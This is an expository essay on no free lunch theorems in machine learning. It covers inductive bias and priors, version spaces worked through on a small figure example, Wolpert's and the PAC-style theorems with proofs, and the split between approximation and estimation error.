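# No free lunch theorems and the role of priors in explaining generalization

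## Why does every learner need an inductive bias?

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the first no free lunch theorems for machine learning in the 1990s. Loosely stated, the theorems show that examples alone never favour one prediction about an unseen case over another. Yet programs that learn from examples often predict unseen cases very well, so they must rely on something besides the examples. That something is an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner choose one prediction over another when the training data allow both. Many researchers express it as a *prior*, a weighting of the possible rules before any data are seen. Which priors work in practice, and why, is a separate question, and researchers still disagree about the answer for deep neural networks.

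### Inputs, labels and errors

In classification, an *input* describes an object, usually as a list of numbers, and a *label* gives the object's category. The *target function* is the true rule that assigns a label to every possible input. The learner has no access to this rule. It receives a *training set*, which is a finite list of inputs with their labels, and returns its own function from inputs to labels. For example, CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels from ten classes, such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. Each input is the list of an image's pixel values, and the learner has to return a function from pixel values to classes.

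Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, give the usual definitions of two error rates. For a function h and a training set of n examples:

- training error of h = (number of training examples that h labels wrongly) / n
- true error of h = probability that h labels a newly drawn input wrongly

The second definition assumes *independent sampling*, meaning that every example, in the training set or later, comes from the same unknown probability distribution and no draw influences another. Because the distribution is unknown, practitioners estimate the true error by the *test error*, the error rate on examples they kept out of training. A learner *generalizes* if its test error is low. Some writers instead use the word to mean a small gap between training and test error, which is equivalent when the training error is zero. Since new draws can repeat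 training inputs, which a learner can get right by memorizing them, *off-training-set error* counts only inputs that are not in the training set.

A *neural network* is a function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights* or parameters. The input passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple operation to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. Every setting of the weights gives a function from inputs to labels. *Gradient descent* is the usual way to find a good setting. It starts from random weights. At each step, it calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the *loss* (a measure of how badly the network fits the training labels), then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent uses only a small batch of examples at each step.

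Bayesian statistics describes learning as a reweighting of functions. The weights after the data come in form the *posterior*:

posterior weight of f ∝ prior weight of f × probability of the training labels if f is the target

If the labels contain no errors, the likelihood is 1 for every function that fits the training set and 0 for the rest. Learning then eliminates the functions that do not fit and rescales the probabilities of the others, which keep their ranking under the prior. This is why *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) equates inductive bias, in Bayesian terms, with the assumptions about the desired function made before seeing any data.

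### Mitchell's argument

In machine learning, the argument that every learner needs a bias goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (Mitchell, 1980) defined bias as any basis for choosing one generalization over another, apart from consistency with the training examples. The argument used the *version space*, the set of all the rules under consideration that agree with every example so far. Mitchell had developed this idea in *Version Spaces* (1977) for Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy.

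A small example shows the problem. If each figure is big or small, red or blue, and a circle or a square, there are 2³ = 8 possible inputs. A target function labels each input yes or no, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible labelings. Suppose the learner receives five examples. The right-hand column of the table counts only rules of one restricted kind.

| Example | Label | Labelings left, of 256 | Conjunctions left, of 28 |
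|---|---|---|---|
| small red square | yes | 128 | 8 |
| big red circle | yes | 64 | 2 |
| small blue square | no | 32 | 1 |
| big blue circle | no | 16 | 1 |
| big blue square | no | 8 | 1 |

Three figures remain unseen: the small red circle, the big red square and the small blue circle. The 8 surviving labelings are the 2³ ways of assigning yes or no to those three. Four of them label the small red circle yes and four label it no, and the other two figures have the same even split. The split must be even because changing a surviving labeling's answer on the small red circle produces another labeling that still fits all five examples, so the labelings come in pairs that disagree about that figure. With N possible inputs and n different ones in the training set, 2^(N−n) labelings survive, and they divide equally on every unseen input.

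A learner that treats all labelings alike "has no rational basis for classifying any unseen instances" (Riddle, 1999, lecture notes on Mitchell's textbook). More data do not help until the training set covers every possible instance. Wolpert formalized this limit in a theorem about every learner's average error on instances outside the training set.

Now suppose the learner considers only *conjunctions*, rules such as "yes if the figure is small and red". A conjunction can require either value of each attribute or ignore it, which gives 3³ = 27 rules. Adding the rule that always answers no makes 28, the same count as in the University of Texas at Austin lecture slides *Classification (Categorization)*. The first example leaves 8 of these. The second shares only its colour with the first, so just "red" and "always yes" remain, and the small blue square eliminates "always yes". After three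 examples, the one remaining rule gives a definite answer for every unseen figure. It answers yes for the small red circle and the big red square, and no for the small blue circle.

The examples did not achieve this by themselves. The restriction had removed 228 of the 256 labelings before the first example came in.

Restricting the learner to conjunctions does not always determine every prediction. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, describes news articles with four attributes, which give 16 possible inputs, and a learner that sees five examples of what a user reads. Two conjunctions fit all five, "about crime" and "about crime and not local". They differ only on local crime articles, so the learner can predict the user's choice for everything else. The restriction can also be wrong. If the small blue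 circle above turns out to be a yes, no conjunction fits, the version space is empty and the learner cannot make any predictions. A single mislabeled example can also empty the version space.

### Excluding functions and favouring them

Limiting a learner to conjunctions is a *restriction bias* because it excludes some functions from the start. A *preference bias* keeps every function and ranks them. The textbook's example is the decision tree, a branching series of questions about the attributes. Decision trees can express any labeling of the combinations of yes/no attributes, but the learning algorithm favours small trees over large ones.

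A prior can express both kinds of bias. For the eight figures, a learner could split half of its prior weight equally among the 28 conjunctions and spread the other half evenly over all 256 labelings. After the five examples, "red" has about 59% of the posterior weight, and the small red circle has a 77% chance of being a yes. The conjunction-only learner was certain it was a yes, and the learner without a bias gave it a 50% chance. If the small blue circle then turns out to be a yes, "red" is ruled out and four equally weighted labelings remain. The learner is back to even odds on the last two figures, but this is still better than the empty version space that the conjunction-only learner would have.

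Riddle calls a preference bias the more desirable of the two. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, goes further and argues that restriction biases are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, because real data may well have structure that the restriction excludes. His running example is a curve built from powers of x,

f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_J x^J,

which he fits by minimizing the misfit to the data plus a penalty Σ γ^j w_j², with γ greater than 1. The penalty grows with the power j. If the data lie on a straight line, countless settings of the coefficients fit them perfectly when J is large, but the line incurs the lowest penalty. Higher powers come in only where the data demand them. Wilson compared plain curves of degree 2 and degree 15 with a penalized curve of degree 15 on three problems of differing complexity, over a range of training-set sizes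 and 100 fits each. The penalized curve did as well as or better than the others throughout. These are toy problems with a penalty that suits them, so the result shows that a soft bias *can* match a hard one at little cost. Wilson also cites work on molecules, where a soft preference for rotational symmetry often did as well as building the symmetry in, and did much better on data where the symmetry held only approximately.

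For networks, Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, separate what a model can represent from what it favours. Draw a model's weights w at random from their prior p(w), and consider how probable a given dataset D then is:

p(D | model) = ∫ p(D | w, model) p(w) dw

The model's *support* is the range of datasets for which this probability exceeds zero. Its inductive biases, in their narrower use of the phrase, are the relative probabilities of the datasets within that range. The probabilities must sum to one, so a model that supports more datasets must on average give each of them less. A straight-line model concentrates its probability on very few datasets and cannot represent even a parabola. Their opposite example is a hypothetical very large network with no built-in structure for images, which supports nearly every dataset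 but spreads its probability too evenly to be much use on photographs. They recommend wide support, with most of the probability on the datasets that the problem at hand is likely to produce. The mixed prior over the eight figures is a small example, since it supports all 256 labelings and gives each conjunction about ten times the weight of any other labeling. On this view, the number of parameters is a poor guide to generalization because it measures neither support nor inductive biases.

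### Hume and Goodman

Philosophers had noticed the same tie much earlier. In 1739, David Hume asked what reasoning leads from past cases to new ones, such as from bread that has nourished us to the next loaf. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument, the inference needs a principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic cannot prove this principle, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction, and any argument from experience already assumes the principle. Nelson Goodman added in 1955 that "resemble" is ambiguous. He defined a thing as *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Before that date, every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colours for the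 rest. The two inferences have the same form, as Skillful Reasoning's *Goodman's New Riddle of Induction* points out, so we need some further reason to extend "green" rather than "grue" to unexamined emeralds.

A change of vocabulary from *Limitations*, another section of the artificial intelligence textbook, shows that Goodman's point also applies to the eight figures. Each figure can be described by three new attributes: whether an odd number of "big", "red" and "circle" hold, whether exactly one of "big" and "red" holds, and whether exactly one of "red" and "circle" holds. These still distinguish all eight figures. After the first four examples in the table, a learner restricted to conjunctions of the old attributes has only the rule "red" left, while one restricted to conjunctions of the new attributes has only "odd". The two rules disagree on all four unseen figures. The fifth example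 refutes "odd", but some other choice of attributes would have given a rule that survived it. So the choice of attributes is already part of the inductive bias, and "prefer the simple rule" has no definite meaning until the attributes are chosen. *Limitations* argues that a preference for what is short in our languages and data formats need not be suspect, because people have developed them to be useful.

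### Networks that can fit any labels

Neural networks' ability to generalize is puzzling because they can represent far more than a few well-chosen functions. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) defines an *overparameterized* network as one with many more parameters than training examples. Such a network can typically fit its training set perfectly in many ways, and each perfect fit is called an *interpolating solution*.

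Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how far this flexibility goes. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same architectures, optimizer and settings. The figures below come from runs without explicit *regularization* (the usual measures against overfitting).

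| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

With ten classes, random guessing gives about 10% accuracy. An Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million ImageNet images whose labels were chosen at random from 1,000 categories.

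A restriction bias loose enough to let a network fit random labels cannot explain the 85.75% test accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. For all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 numbers per image, such a network needs 123,072 weights, less than a tenth as many as the networks in the table have. Some setting of those weights therefore labels all 50,000 training images correctly and all 10,000 test images wrongly, and nothing in the training set rules it out. Gradient descent on real networks finds solutions that do much better on the test images, so there must be some preference among the interpolating solutions.

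Explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, seems to explain little of the preference. Adding that penalty to the Inception run raised test accuracy only from 85.75% to 86.03%, and Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, likewise concludes that explicit regularization cannot account for the success of deep learning. The preference also varies between networks. Inception and the plain three-layer network have about the same number of parameters and fit the same images perfectly, yet their test accuracies differ by 33 percentage points.

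Wilson finds none of this mysterious. He thinks a flexible set of functions and a preference for simple ones are enough to explain it, and that models other than neural networks behave the same way. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that a preference must decide between functions that fit the data equally well. But they think the explanation is incomplete, because calling the preferred functions simple does not show why simple functions should be the right ones for photographs of frogs and trucks.

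## What does it mean that all learners are equal on average?

After the five examples, three of the eight figures remain unseen and 8 labelings still fit. Whatever a learner predicts for those three figures, one of the 8 labelings agrees with it on all of them, three contradict it on one figure, three on two figures, and one on all three. The average number of errors is therefore (0 × 1 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 1) / 8 = 1.5, which is half of the unseen figures. The learner that prefers conjunctions, one that predicts the opposite, and one that guesses by flipping a coin all have this average.

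Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that this holds for learners in general. For two labels and a finite number of possible inputs, a simple version of the theorem is:

*Every learner has an average off-training-set error of exactly 1/2, if the average gives every target function equal weight.*

The theorem concerns only inputs outside the training set. It uses *zero-one loss*, which counts a wrong label as 1 and a right label as 0. It gives equal weight to every possible target function, and most of these look like random noise. The learner can be well designed, deliberately bad or random, as long as its only information about the target function is the training set.

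### The proof

Suppose there are N possible inputs and k labels, and the training set contains n different inputs, with n less than N.

1. Each of the N − n unseen inputs can have any of the k labels, so k^(N−n) target functions agree with the training set.
2. Pick one unseen input. Exactly k^(N−n−1) of those functions give it any particular label. Whatever the learner predicts there, it is right for a fraction 1/k of the functions and wrong for the rest.
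3. The same is true of every other unseen input. The average off-training-set error over these functions is therefore 1 − 1/k, even if some unseen inputs are much more common than others.
4. The remaining target functions would have given the training inputs different labels. Steps 1 to 3 apply to each such set of labels, so the average over all k^N functions is also 1 − 1/k.
5. Averaging over different choices of training inputs changes nothing, provided that the choice does not depend on the target.

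With two labels, the result is 1/2. The count in the first two steps follows *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026), which illustrates it with functions that take a whole number from 0 to 18 and return another. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. The rule "return x" gives 0. The rule "return x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), and keep the remainder after dividing by 19" also fits the three examples but gives 9. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit, about 288 quintillion, and exactly 19¹⁵ of them give each of the 19 possible answers, so any answer is wrong for 18 out of every 19 of these functions.

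Correcting the learner after every prediction doesn't help either. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) imagine someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are 8 possible histories. A learner needs a prediction for each of the 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible records of earlier days, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible learners. Each makes no errors in 1 history, one error in 3, two errors in 3 and three errors in 1, because every morning both outcomes are still possible and exactly one contradicts the prediction.

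The result also holds when labels are noisy. The target then specifies the probability of each label for each input, and the uniform average is taken over these probabilities. Wolpert's original theorem allows any distribution over inputs and, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain, averages only over the ways labels can depend on inputs.

The theorem also has a form that compares two learners directly. Suppose learners A and B have seen the same five examples and disagree about some of the unseen figures. If a labeling fits the examples, reversing its answers on just the figures they disagree about gives another labeling that fits, with A's and B's errors exchanged. The labelings on which A does better therefore match up one to one with those on which B does better. This is the core of Wolpert's claim that, loosely speaking, there are "as many" targets for which A beats B as the other way round.

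Wolpert, in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, proved that a priori reasoning alone cannot justify any correlation between fitting the training set and doing well on inputs outside it. This applies even to a network that fits its training set perfectly. Anyone who trains a network by gradient descent and trusts its predictions is therefore implicitly assuming something about the physical world.

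### How the learner and the targets have to match

Wolpert's Bayesian framework makes that assumption visible. It describes both the learner and the target by probabilities, given the training set D:

expected error = Σ_h Σ_f P(h | D) × P(f | D) × error(h, f)

Here P(h | D) is the probability that the learner returns the function h, P(f | D) is the probability that f is the target, and error(h, f) is the off-training-set error of h when f is the target. For a single unseen input x and zero-one loss, the formula reduces to

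expected error at x = 1 − Σ_y q(y) × p(y)

where q(y) is the probability that the learner predicts label y and p(y) is the probability that y is correct. The sum is an *inner product*, a standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers line up. It is large when the learner puts its probability on the labels that targets really tend to have. A Bayesian learner's own prior influences q but has no effect on p, which depends on how targets arise in the world. A prior therefore helps only to the extent that it matches the targets.

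For example, suppose half of all targets are randomly chosen conjunctions and the other half are random labelings of the eight figures. This is the mixed prior from the previous section, used here to describe how targets are generated rather than what a learner believes. After the five examples, the small red circle is a yes with probability 0.77. A learner that follows the rule "red" answers yes and is wrong 23% of the time, while one that reverses the rule is wrong 77% of the time. A learner that randomly answers yes with probability 0.77 has an expected error of 36%, and one that flips a fair coin has an expected error of 50%.

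If all 256 labelings are equally probable, p(yes) and p(no) are both 1/2. Since q(yes) and q(no) add up to 1, the inner product is then 1/2 for every learner, which is the theorem's result.

Since the formula treats learner and target alike, the average can run over learners instead of targets. For any fixed target, if every possible set of predictions for the unseen figures gets equal weight, the average error is again 1/2. Wolpert pointed out in a working paper that results of this kind hold for every prior over targets. They don't assume that every target is equally probable, but they average over learners that nobody would use.

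### Inputs the learner has already seen

Wolpert considers off-training-set error the more natural measure of generalization, since a learner can get old inputs right by looking them up. Most of learning theory uses the true error, which includes them. If u is the probability that a new draw falls outside the training set, the two are related as follows:

true error = (1 − u) × error on seen inputs + u × off-training-set error

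Learners can differ in average true error even when every target has the same weight. If the eight figures are equally common and five have appeared, u is 3/8. A learner that memorizes the five examples has an average true error of 3/8 × 1/2 = 3/16, or about 19%. One that ignores them and tosses a coin has 50%, and one that contradicts them has about 81%. All of the difference comes from the five seen figures, so two learners that both reproduce the training labels still tie.

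How much this matters depends on the data. With only a few possible inputs, test inputs often repeat training inputs, and a critic can fairly object that off-training-set error leaves out much of what a learner will face. Exact repeats are rare among photographs, so u is close to 1 and the two kinds of error are nearly equal.

True error and off-training-set error can differ widely when u, the share of new draws that are unseen, is small. If only 1% of new draws are unseen, a learner can get all of those wrong and still have a true error of 1%. Roos, Grünwald and colleagues (2006), in *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, found that off-training-set error may differ significantly from training error, with high probability, even in large samples. They also derived a limit on the gap that depends on the data. Wolpert showed that a low training error, a large training set and a restricted set of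 functions, even together, do not make a low off-training-set error probable. The guarantees of PAC (probably approximately correct) learning concern true error instead.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that off-training-set error is clearly the better measure when labels are noisy. If small red circles are labeled yes only 70% of the time, seeing one does not settle what to predict for the next, so a learner still has something to learn about an input it has already seen.

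Off-training-set error can also get worse with more data. *Off-Training-Set Error for the Gibbs and the Bayes Optimal Generalizers* (Grossman, Knill and Wolpert, 1995) shows that this can happen even to the best possible learner when some inputs are more common than others. Suppose there are only two inputs. The common one makes up 90% of draws and its label is always yes. The rare one makes up 10%, and its label is yes for half of all targets. A learner that knows all this but has seen no examples errs on 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of draws. Now it sees one example. With 90% probability this is the common input, so the learner is tested only on the rare one, where its expected error is 50%. Otherwise it is tested only on the common input, where its error is zero. The expected off-training-set error rises from 5% to 45% because the example usually removes the easy input from the test. The expected true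 error still falls, from 5% to 4.5%, since the example sometimes reveals the rare input's label.

### Is generalization a zero-sum game?

Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, interpreted the same mathematics differently. If performance means accuracy above chance, then good performance in some learning situations requires an equal amount of bad performance in others. On the three unseen figures, a learner's performance is +1/2 for one labeling, +1/6 for three, −1/6 for three and −1/2 for the last. These sum to zero whatever the learner predicts.

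Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accepted the law but objected that it sums performance over all targets "without regard to the probability with which each concept occurs", which makes it relevant only in a uniformly random universe. They proposed *expected generalization performance*, which weights each target by its probability. When half of all targets are conjunctions, the learner that follows "red" has an expected performance of 77% − 50% = 27 percentage points, and nothing cancels it. Expected performance is conserved only if the universe has certain symmetries, and they see no a priori reason to believe it does.

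A uniform distribution over targets is a strong assumption, though it may look like a neutral way to express ignorance. Choosing one of the 256 labelings at random is the same as tossing a separate fair coin for each of the eight figures. The first five tosses contain no information about the other three, so even an ideal Bayesian who starts from this prior gives each unseen figure a 50% chance of either label. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore argue that the uniform distribution amounts to an explicit assumption that learning is impossible.

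Wolpert (2020) argues in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that their importance lies in analyzing non-uniform distributions and in comparing algorithms without assuming any distribution. The one-to-one matching of labelings assumes no distribution, since it only counts targets. But equal counts justify indifference between A and B only if the targets on each side matter equally, which amounts to assuming uniform weights again. The objection by Rao and colleagues is therefore a good objection to the claim that all learners are equally good in practice, but it does not remove the need for some weighting of targets that the training data do not supply.

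Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019), in *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*, later proved a conservation law for bias itself. They treat learning as a search through a finite set Ω, such as the set of all labelings. The aim is to find a member of a *target set* t, for example the labelings that are accurate enough. An *information resource*, such as a training set, guides the search and comes from some distribution D. If t has k members, then

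bias towards t = average probability of hitting t per query − k / |Ω|

where k / |Ω| is the success rate of picking members of Ω blindly. For a fixed D, an algorithm's biases towards all the target sets of size k add up to zero. The proof takes two steps. The algorithm has a total probability of 1 to spread over Ω, and each member of Ω belongs to equally many target sets. So an average target set receives exactly k / |Ω|.

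There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight surviving labelings as a target set, and 35 of these sets include "red". The learner that settles on "red" after the five examples has a bias of +1/2 towards each of those 35 sets and −1/2 towards each of the others.

An algorithm can be strongly biased towards only a small fraction of small target sets. If a target set makes up a fraction p of Ω, an algorithm can have a bias of b or more towards at most p / (p + b) of the target sets of that size. With p = 0.001 and b = 0.5, the limit is about 0.2%.

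Montañez and colleagues also prove that an algorithm without bias does no better than blind sampling, and present this as a generalization of Mitchell's argument. They define bias as the margin over blind sampling, so the result follows almost immediately. This differs from inductive bias in the usual sense, because a learner with strong but mistaken preferences has a negative bias towards the target by their measure.

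Their sum also keeps the training data D fixed while the target changes. In ordinary learning, a different target would have produced different training labels, so a learner can still do well on many targets, each with its own data. The law establishes that, for given data, putting more probability on one answer leaves less for the others. According to AIhub's *A first principles theory of neural network generalization* (2021), a more specific law holds for kernel regression, which predicts from weighted similarities to the training examples. The total there equals the number of training examples.

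### Differences that survive the average

The equality depends on the loss function. Under zero-one loss with k labels, every guess is wrong for exactly k − 1 of them, so all guesses have the same average error. Under other loss functions, some guesses can do better on average than others, and the companion paper *The Existence of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) covers the distinctions between learners that remain. For example, a learner might predict any number from 0 (no) to 1 (yes). The table gives the average loss on an unseen input whose label is equally often 0 and 1.

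| Loss | Predict 0 | Predict 0.5 | Predict 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the true label | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Squared distance | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Distance, counted ten times when the true label is 1 | 5 | 2.75 | 0.5 |

Under squared distance, a learner that always predicts 0.5 has a lower average error than any learner that favors 0 or 1. When wrongly answering no is worse than wrongly answering yes, as it might be in screening for a disease, always answering yes is best on average. Neither result assumes that some targets are more probable than others.

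However, neither learner has learned anything. The average loss on an unseen input depends only on the number predicted for it, not on which input it is or what the training data were. Randomly shuffling a learner's predictions among the unseen inputs would therefore leave its average loss unchanged. Wolpert finds in his working paper that average error cannot justify an algorithm from first principles under these losses either, because a "randomized" version of the same algorithm does equally well.

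Even when the averages are equal, the spread of errors can differ. If the loss is the plain distance in the first row, the learner that always predicts 0.5 has an error of 0.5 on each of the 8 labelings that fit. The error of a learner that predicts only 0 or 1 ranges from 0 to 1 across those labelings.

Learners can also differ under zero-one loss when the comparison averages over training sets. Suppose there are only two figures, a circle and a square. A learner sees the label of one, chosen at random, and predicts the label of the other. One learner, the copier, repeats the label it has seen, and a second learner always answers yes.

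| Circle | Square | Copier's error | Error of "always yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0 | 0 |
| no | no | 0 | 1 |
| yes | no | 1 | 1/2 |
| no | yes | 1 | 1/2 |

Both learners average 1/2 over the four targets. "Always yes" wins on two targets and loses on one, but by twice the margin, so the claim about "as many" targets is only loosely true. Wins and losses match exactly for any single training set, but after averaging over training sets, one large loss can balance two small wins.

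A *minimax* comparison looks at the worst case, here the largest margin by which one learner can lose to another. The copier is safer by this standard because it never trails "always yes" by more than 1/2. Wolpert's working paper reports that cross-validation, which chooses the algorithm that does best on held-out examples, may likewise have better minimax properties than choosing the one that does worst.

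But the result depends on which learner the copier is compared with. Against a learner that always predicts the reverse of the label it has seen, the copier does better by a margin of 1 on two targets and worse by the same margin on the other two.

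## Why can no learner succeed on every distribution?

The average-case theorem gives every target function the same weight, so a critic can escape its conclusion by rejecting the weights. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove a no free lunch theorem that needs no weights. It belongs to the theory of *PAC learning*, whose guarantees must hold for every distribution of examples:

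*Take any learner for problems with two labels and give it m examples, where m is less than half the number of possible inputs. Then there is a distribution of examples on which some function makes no errors, yet with probability at least 1/7 the learner's function has a true error of at least 1/8.*

The probability refers to the random draw of the training set. Some function gets every label right, so noisy labels can't explain the learner's error. Image classification easily meets the condition on m. For example, CIFAR-10's training set has 50,000 images, while about 10^7398 images are possible in its format.

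The exact fractions don't matter much. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) has a version with 1/10 in both places. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) formalizes the textbook's theorem so that a computer can check the proof.

### The proof

1. Pick 2m inputs and make them equally likely. There are 2^(2m) ways to label them, and each labeling defines a distribution on which that labeling makes no errors.
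2. Draw m examples. They cover at most m of the 2m inputs, so at least half of the inputs remain unseen.
3. As in the average-case theorem, the learner's error on any particular unseen input averages 1/2 over the labelings that agree with the training set.
4. At least half of the inputs have an average error of 1/2, so the average true error over all labelings is at least 1/4.
5. If the average is at least 1/4, at least one labeling has an expected error of 1/4 or more. Make that labeling the target.
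6. Let p be the probability that the true error reaches 1/8. The error is at most 1 when it does and below 1/8 when it doesn't, so

1/4 ≤ p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1/8

and therefore p ≥ 1/7.

Step 6 is a form of Markov's inequality, which lecture notes from the University of British Columbia apply to accuracy instead of error.

With the eight figures, m can be 4, since the proof also works for exactly half of the inputs. Four random draws miss a given figure with probability (7/8)⁴, or about 59%, so a learner that memorizes its examples has an average error of about 29% over the 256 labelings. If it answers no for every figure it hasn't seen, it makes no errors when the target is "always no". Its expected error is 59% when the target is "always yes", so a very simple rule can be a bad target for a particular learner.

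The 1/4 comes from using only 2m inputs. With N equally likely inputs, a sample of size m leaves at least 1 − m/N of them unseen, so the average error is at least (1 − m/N)/2, which is 49.5% for N = 100m. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) give the general result in *Statistical Learning Theory*: for every learner and every sample size, some distribution without noise brings the expected error arbitrarily close to 1/2. The problem also gets harder with more labels. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, replace the 1/4 with (k − 1)/(2k) for k labels, which is 45% for ten classes.

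### How the two theorems differ

The UBC notes point out that basically the same proof strategy leads to Wolpert's average-case theorem. The two results still support different conclusions.

| | Average-case theorem | PAC theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Average error over all targets, equally weighted | Error on a bad distribution for the given learner |
| Test inputs that repeat training inputs | Left out | Counted |
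| Order of the claims | For every learner, the average over the same set of targets is 1/2 | For every learner there is a distribution, which may differ between learners |
| Size of the training set | Anything short of all inputs | Less than half of the inputs |
| Conclusion | No learner beats another on average if all targets count equally | No learner succeeds on every distribution |

Wolpert compares leaving out repeated inputs to studying only search algorithms that never revisit a point. The PAC theorem includes repeated inputs, so its proof gives 1/4 for 2m inputs instead of the average-case theorem's 1/2.

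The PAC theorem shows that every learner has a bad distribution, which may differ from learner to learner. No distribution in the proof defeats every learner, because a learner that ignores its data and always returns the right labeling for that distribution has zero error. The theorem also does not establish how often a learner's bad distributions occur in practice.

### Which classes can a learner learn?

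A set of functions, usually called a *class*, is *PAC learnable* if there is a learner that, for any error level ε and failure probability δ above zero, has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ when given enough examples. This must hold for every distribution on which some function in the class makes no errors, and the number of examples needed can depend on ε and δ but not on the distribution.

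The class of all functions on an infinite set of inputs is not PAC learnable. Suppose m examples were enough to guarantee that a learner's error is at most 10% with probability at least 90%. An infinite set contains 2m inputs, so by the no free lunch theorem there is a distribution on which the learner's error is at least 12.5% with probability at least 14%. This contradicts the guarantee, and the same argument applies for every m.

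On a finite set of inputs, a learner can make the promise, but it can need a very large number of examples. Suppose each figure has 100 yes/no attributes instead of three, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. If any labeling could be the target, the theorem implies that no learner can make the 10% and 90% promise with fewer than 2⁹⁹ examples, or about 6 × 10²⁹.

If the target must be a conjunction, 1,065 examples are enough to give a learner at least a 90% chance of a true error of 10% or less, whatever the distribution of inputs. The learner can return any conjunction that fits its examples. There are 3¹⁰⁰ + 1 conjunctions, and one with a true error above 10% fits n random examples with probability below 0.9^n. The probability that any such conjunction fits the whole training set is therefore at most (3¹⁰⁰ + 1) × 0.9^n, which drops below 10% at n = 1,065. The guarantee doesn't apply if the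 target isn't a conjunction.

### Approximation and estimation error

Restricting the class therefore reduces one source of error and may add another. Call the lowest error that any function could achieve the *Bayes error*. It is zero without noise, and 10% if chance reverses a tenth of the labels. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf split a learner's excess over this level into two parts:

true error − Bayes error = estimation error + approximation error

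- *estimation error* = true error of the learner's function − lowest true error in the class
- *approximation error* = lowest true error in the class − Bayes error

Estimation error arises because the learner has to use limited data to choose a function from the class. Approximation error arises because the class may not contain a good function, and more data cannot reduce this error while the class stays the same.

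Suppose the eight figures are equally likely and the true rule is "odd", which answers yes if an odd number of "big", "red" and "circle" hold. The best conjunction picks out one of the four odd figures and misses the other three, so the approximation error is 3/8, or 37.5%. The class of all 256 labelings has no approximation error, but a learner that chooses from it with four examples has an average error of at least 29%, as calculated above, and all of this is estimation error.

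Stefanus (2018), in *Foundations for Machine Learning*, describes the choice of a class of functions as prior knowledge, namely the belief that one of its members has low error. The mathematics of estimation error can't supply this belief. Ebtekar and colleagues show this with two classes of functions on the numbers 0 to 18. The first contains every function of the form ax + b, and the second every function of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Each has 19² = 361 members, so a bound that depends only on the number of functions is the same for both. But only the first class contains the target "return x", and it contains none of the cubics in the second. Learning theory recommends a small class but gives no reason to prefer one of these to the other.

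### Methods that converge on every distribution

Some learners nevertheless have an error that approaches the Bayes error on every distribution. Statisticians call them *universally consistent*. According to von Luxburg and Schölkopf, nobody knew whether any existed until Charles Stone proved in 1977 that the *k-nearest-neighbour* method is one. This method labels a new input by a majority vote among the k training inputs closest to it. For inputs that are lists of numbers, its error converges to the Bayes error if, as the number of examples n grows, k grows without limit but k/n goes to zero.

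Both conditions matter because a larger k averages out the noise and a small k/n keeps the voters close to the new input. For example, suppose every input has a 90% chance of being labeled yes. The best rule is to always predict yes, which is wrong 10% of the time. With k = 1, the method copies a single label and errs on 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of new inputs, however many examples it has.

An example shows why this doesn't contradict the PAC theorem. The numbers from 0 to 1 are divided into N stripes of equal width, and a coin flip decides each stripe's label. If N is much larger than the number of training examples, n, almost every new input falls in a stripe without any training examples. Its neighbours lie in other stripes, whose labels are unrelated to its own, so the error is typically close to 50%. If n is much larger than N and k is small compared with n/N, the k neighbours that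 vote mostly come from the same stripe as the input, and the error is close to zero.

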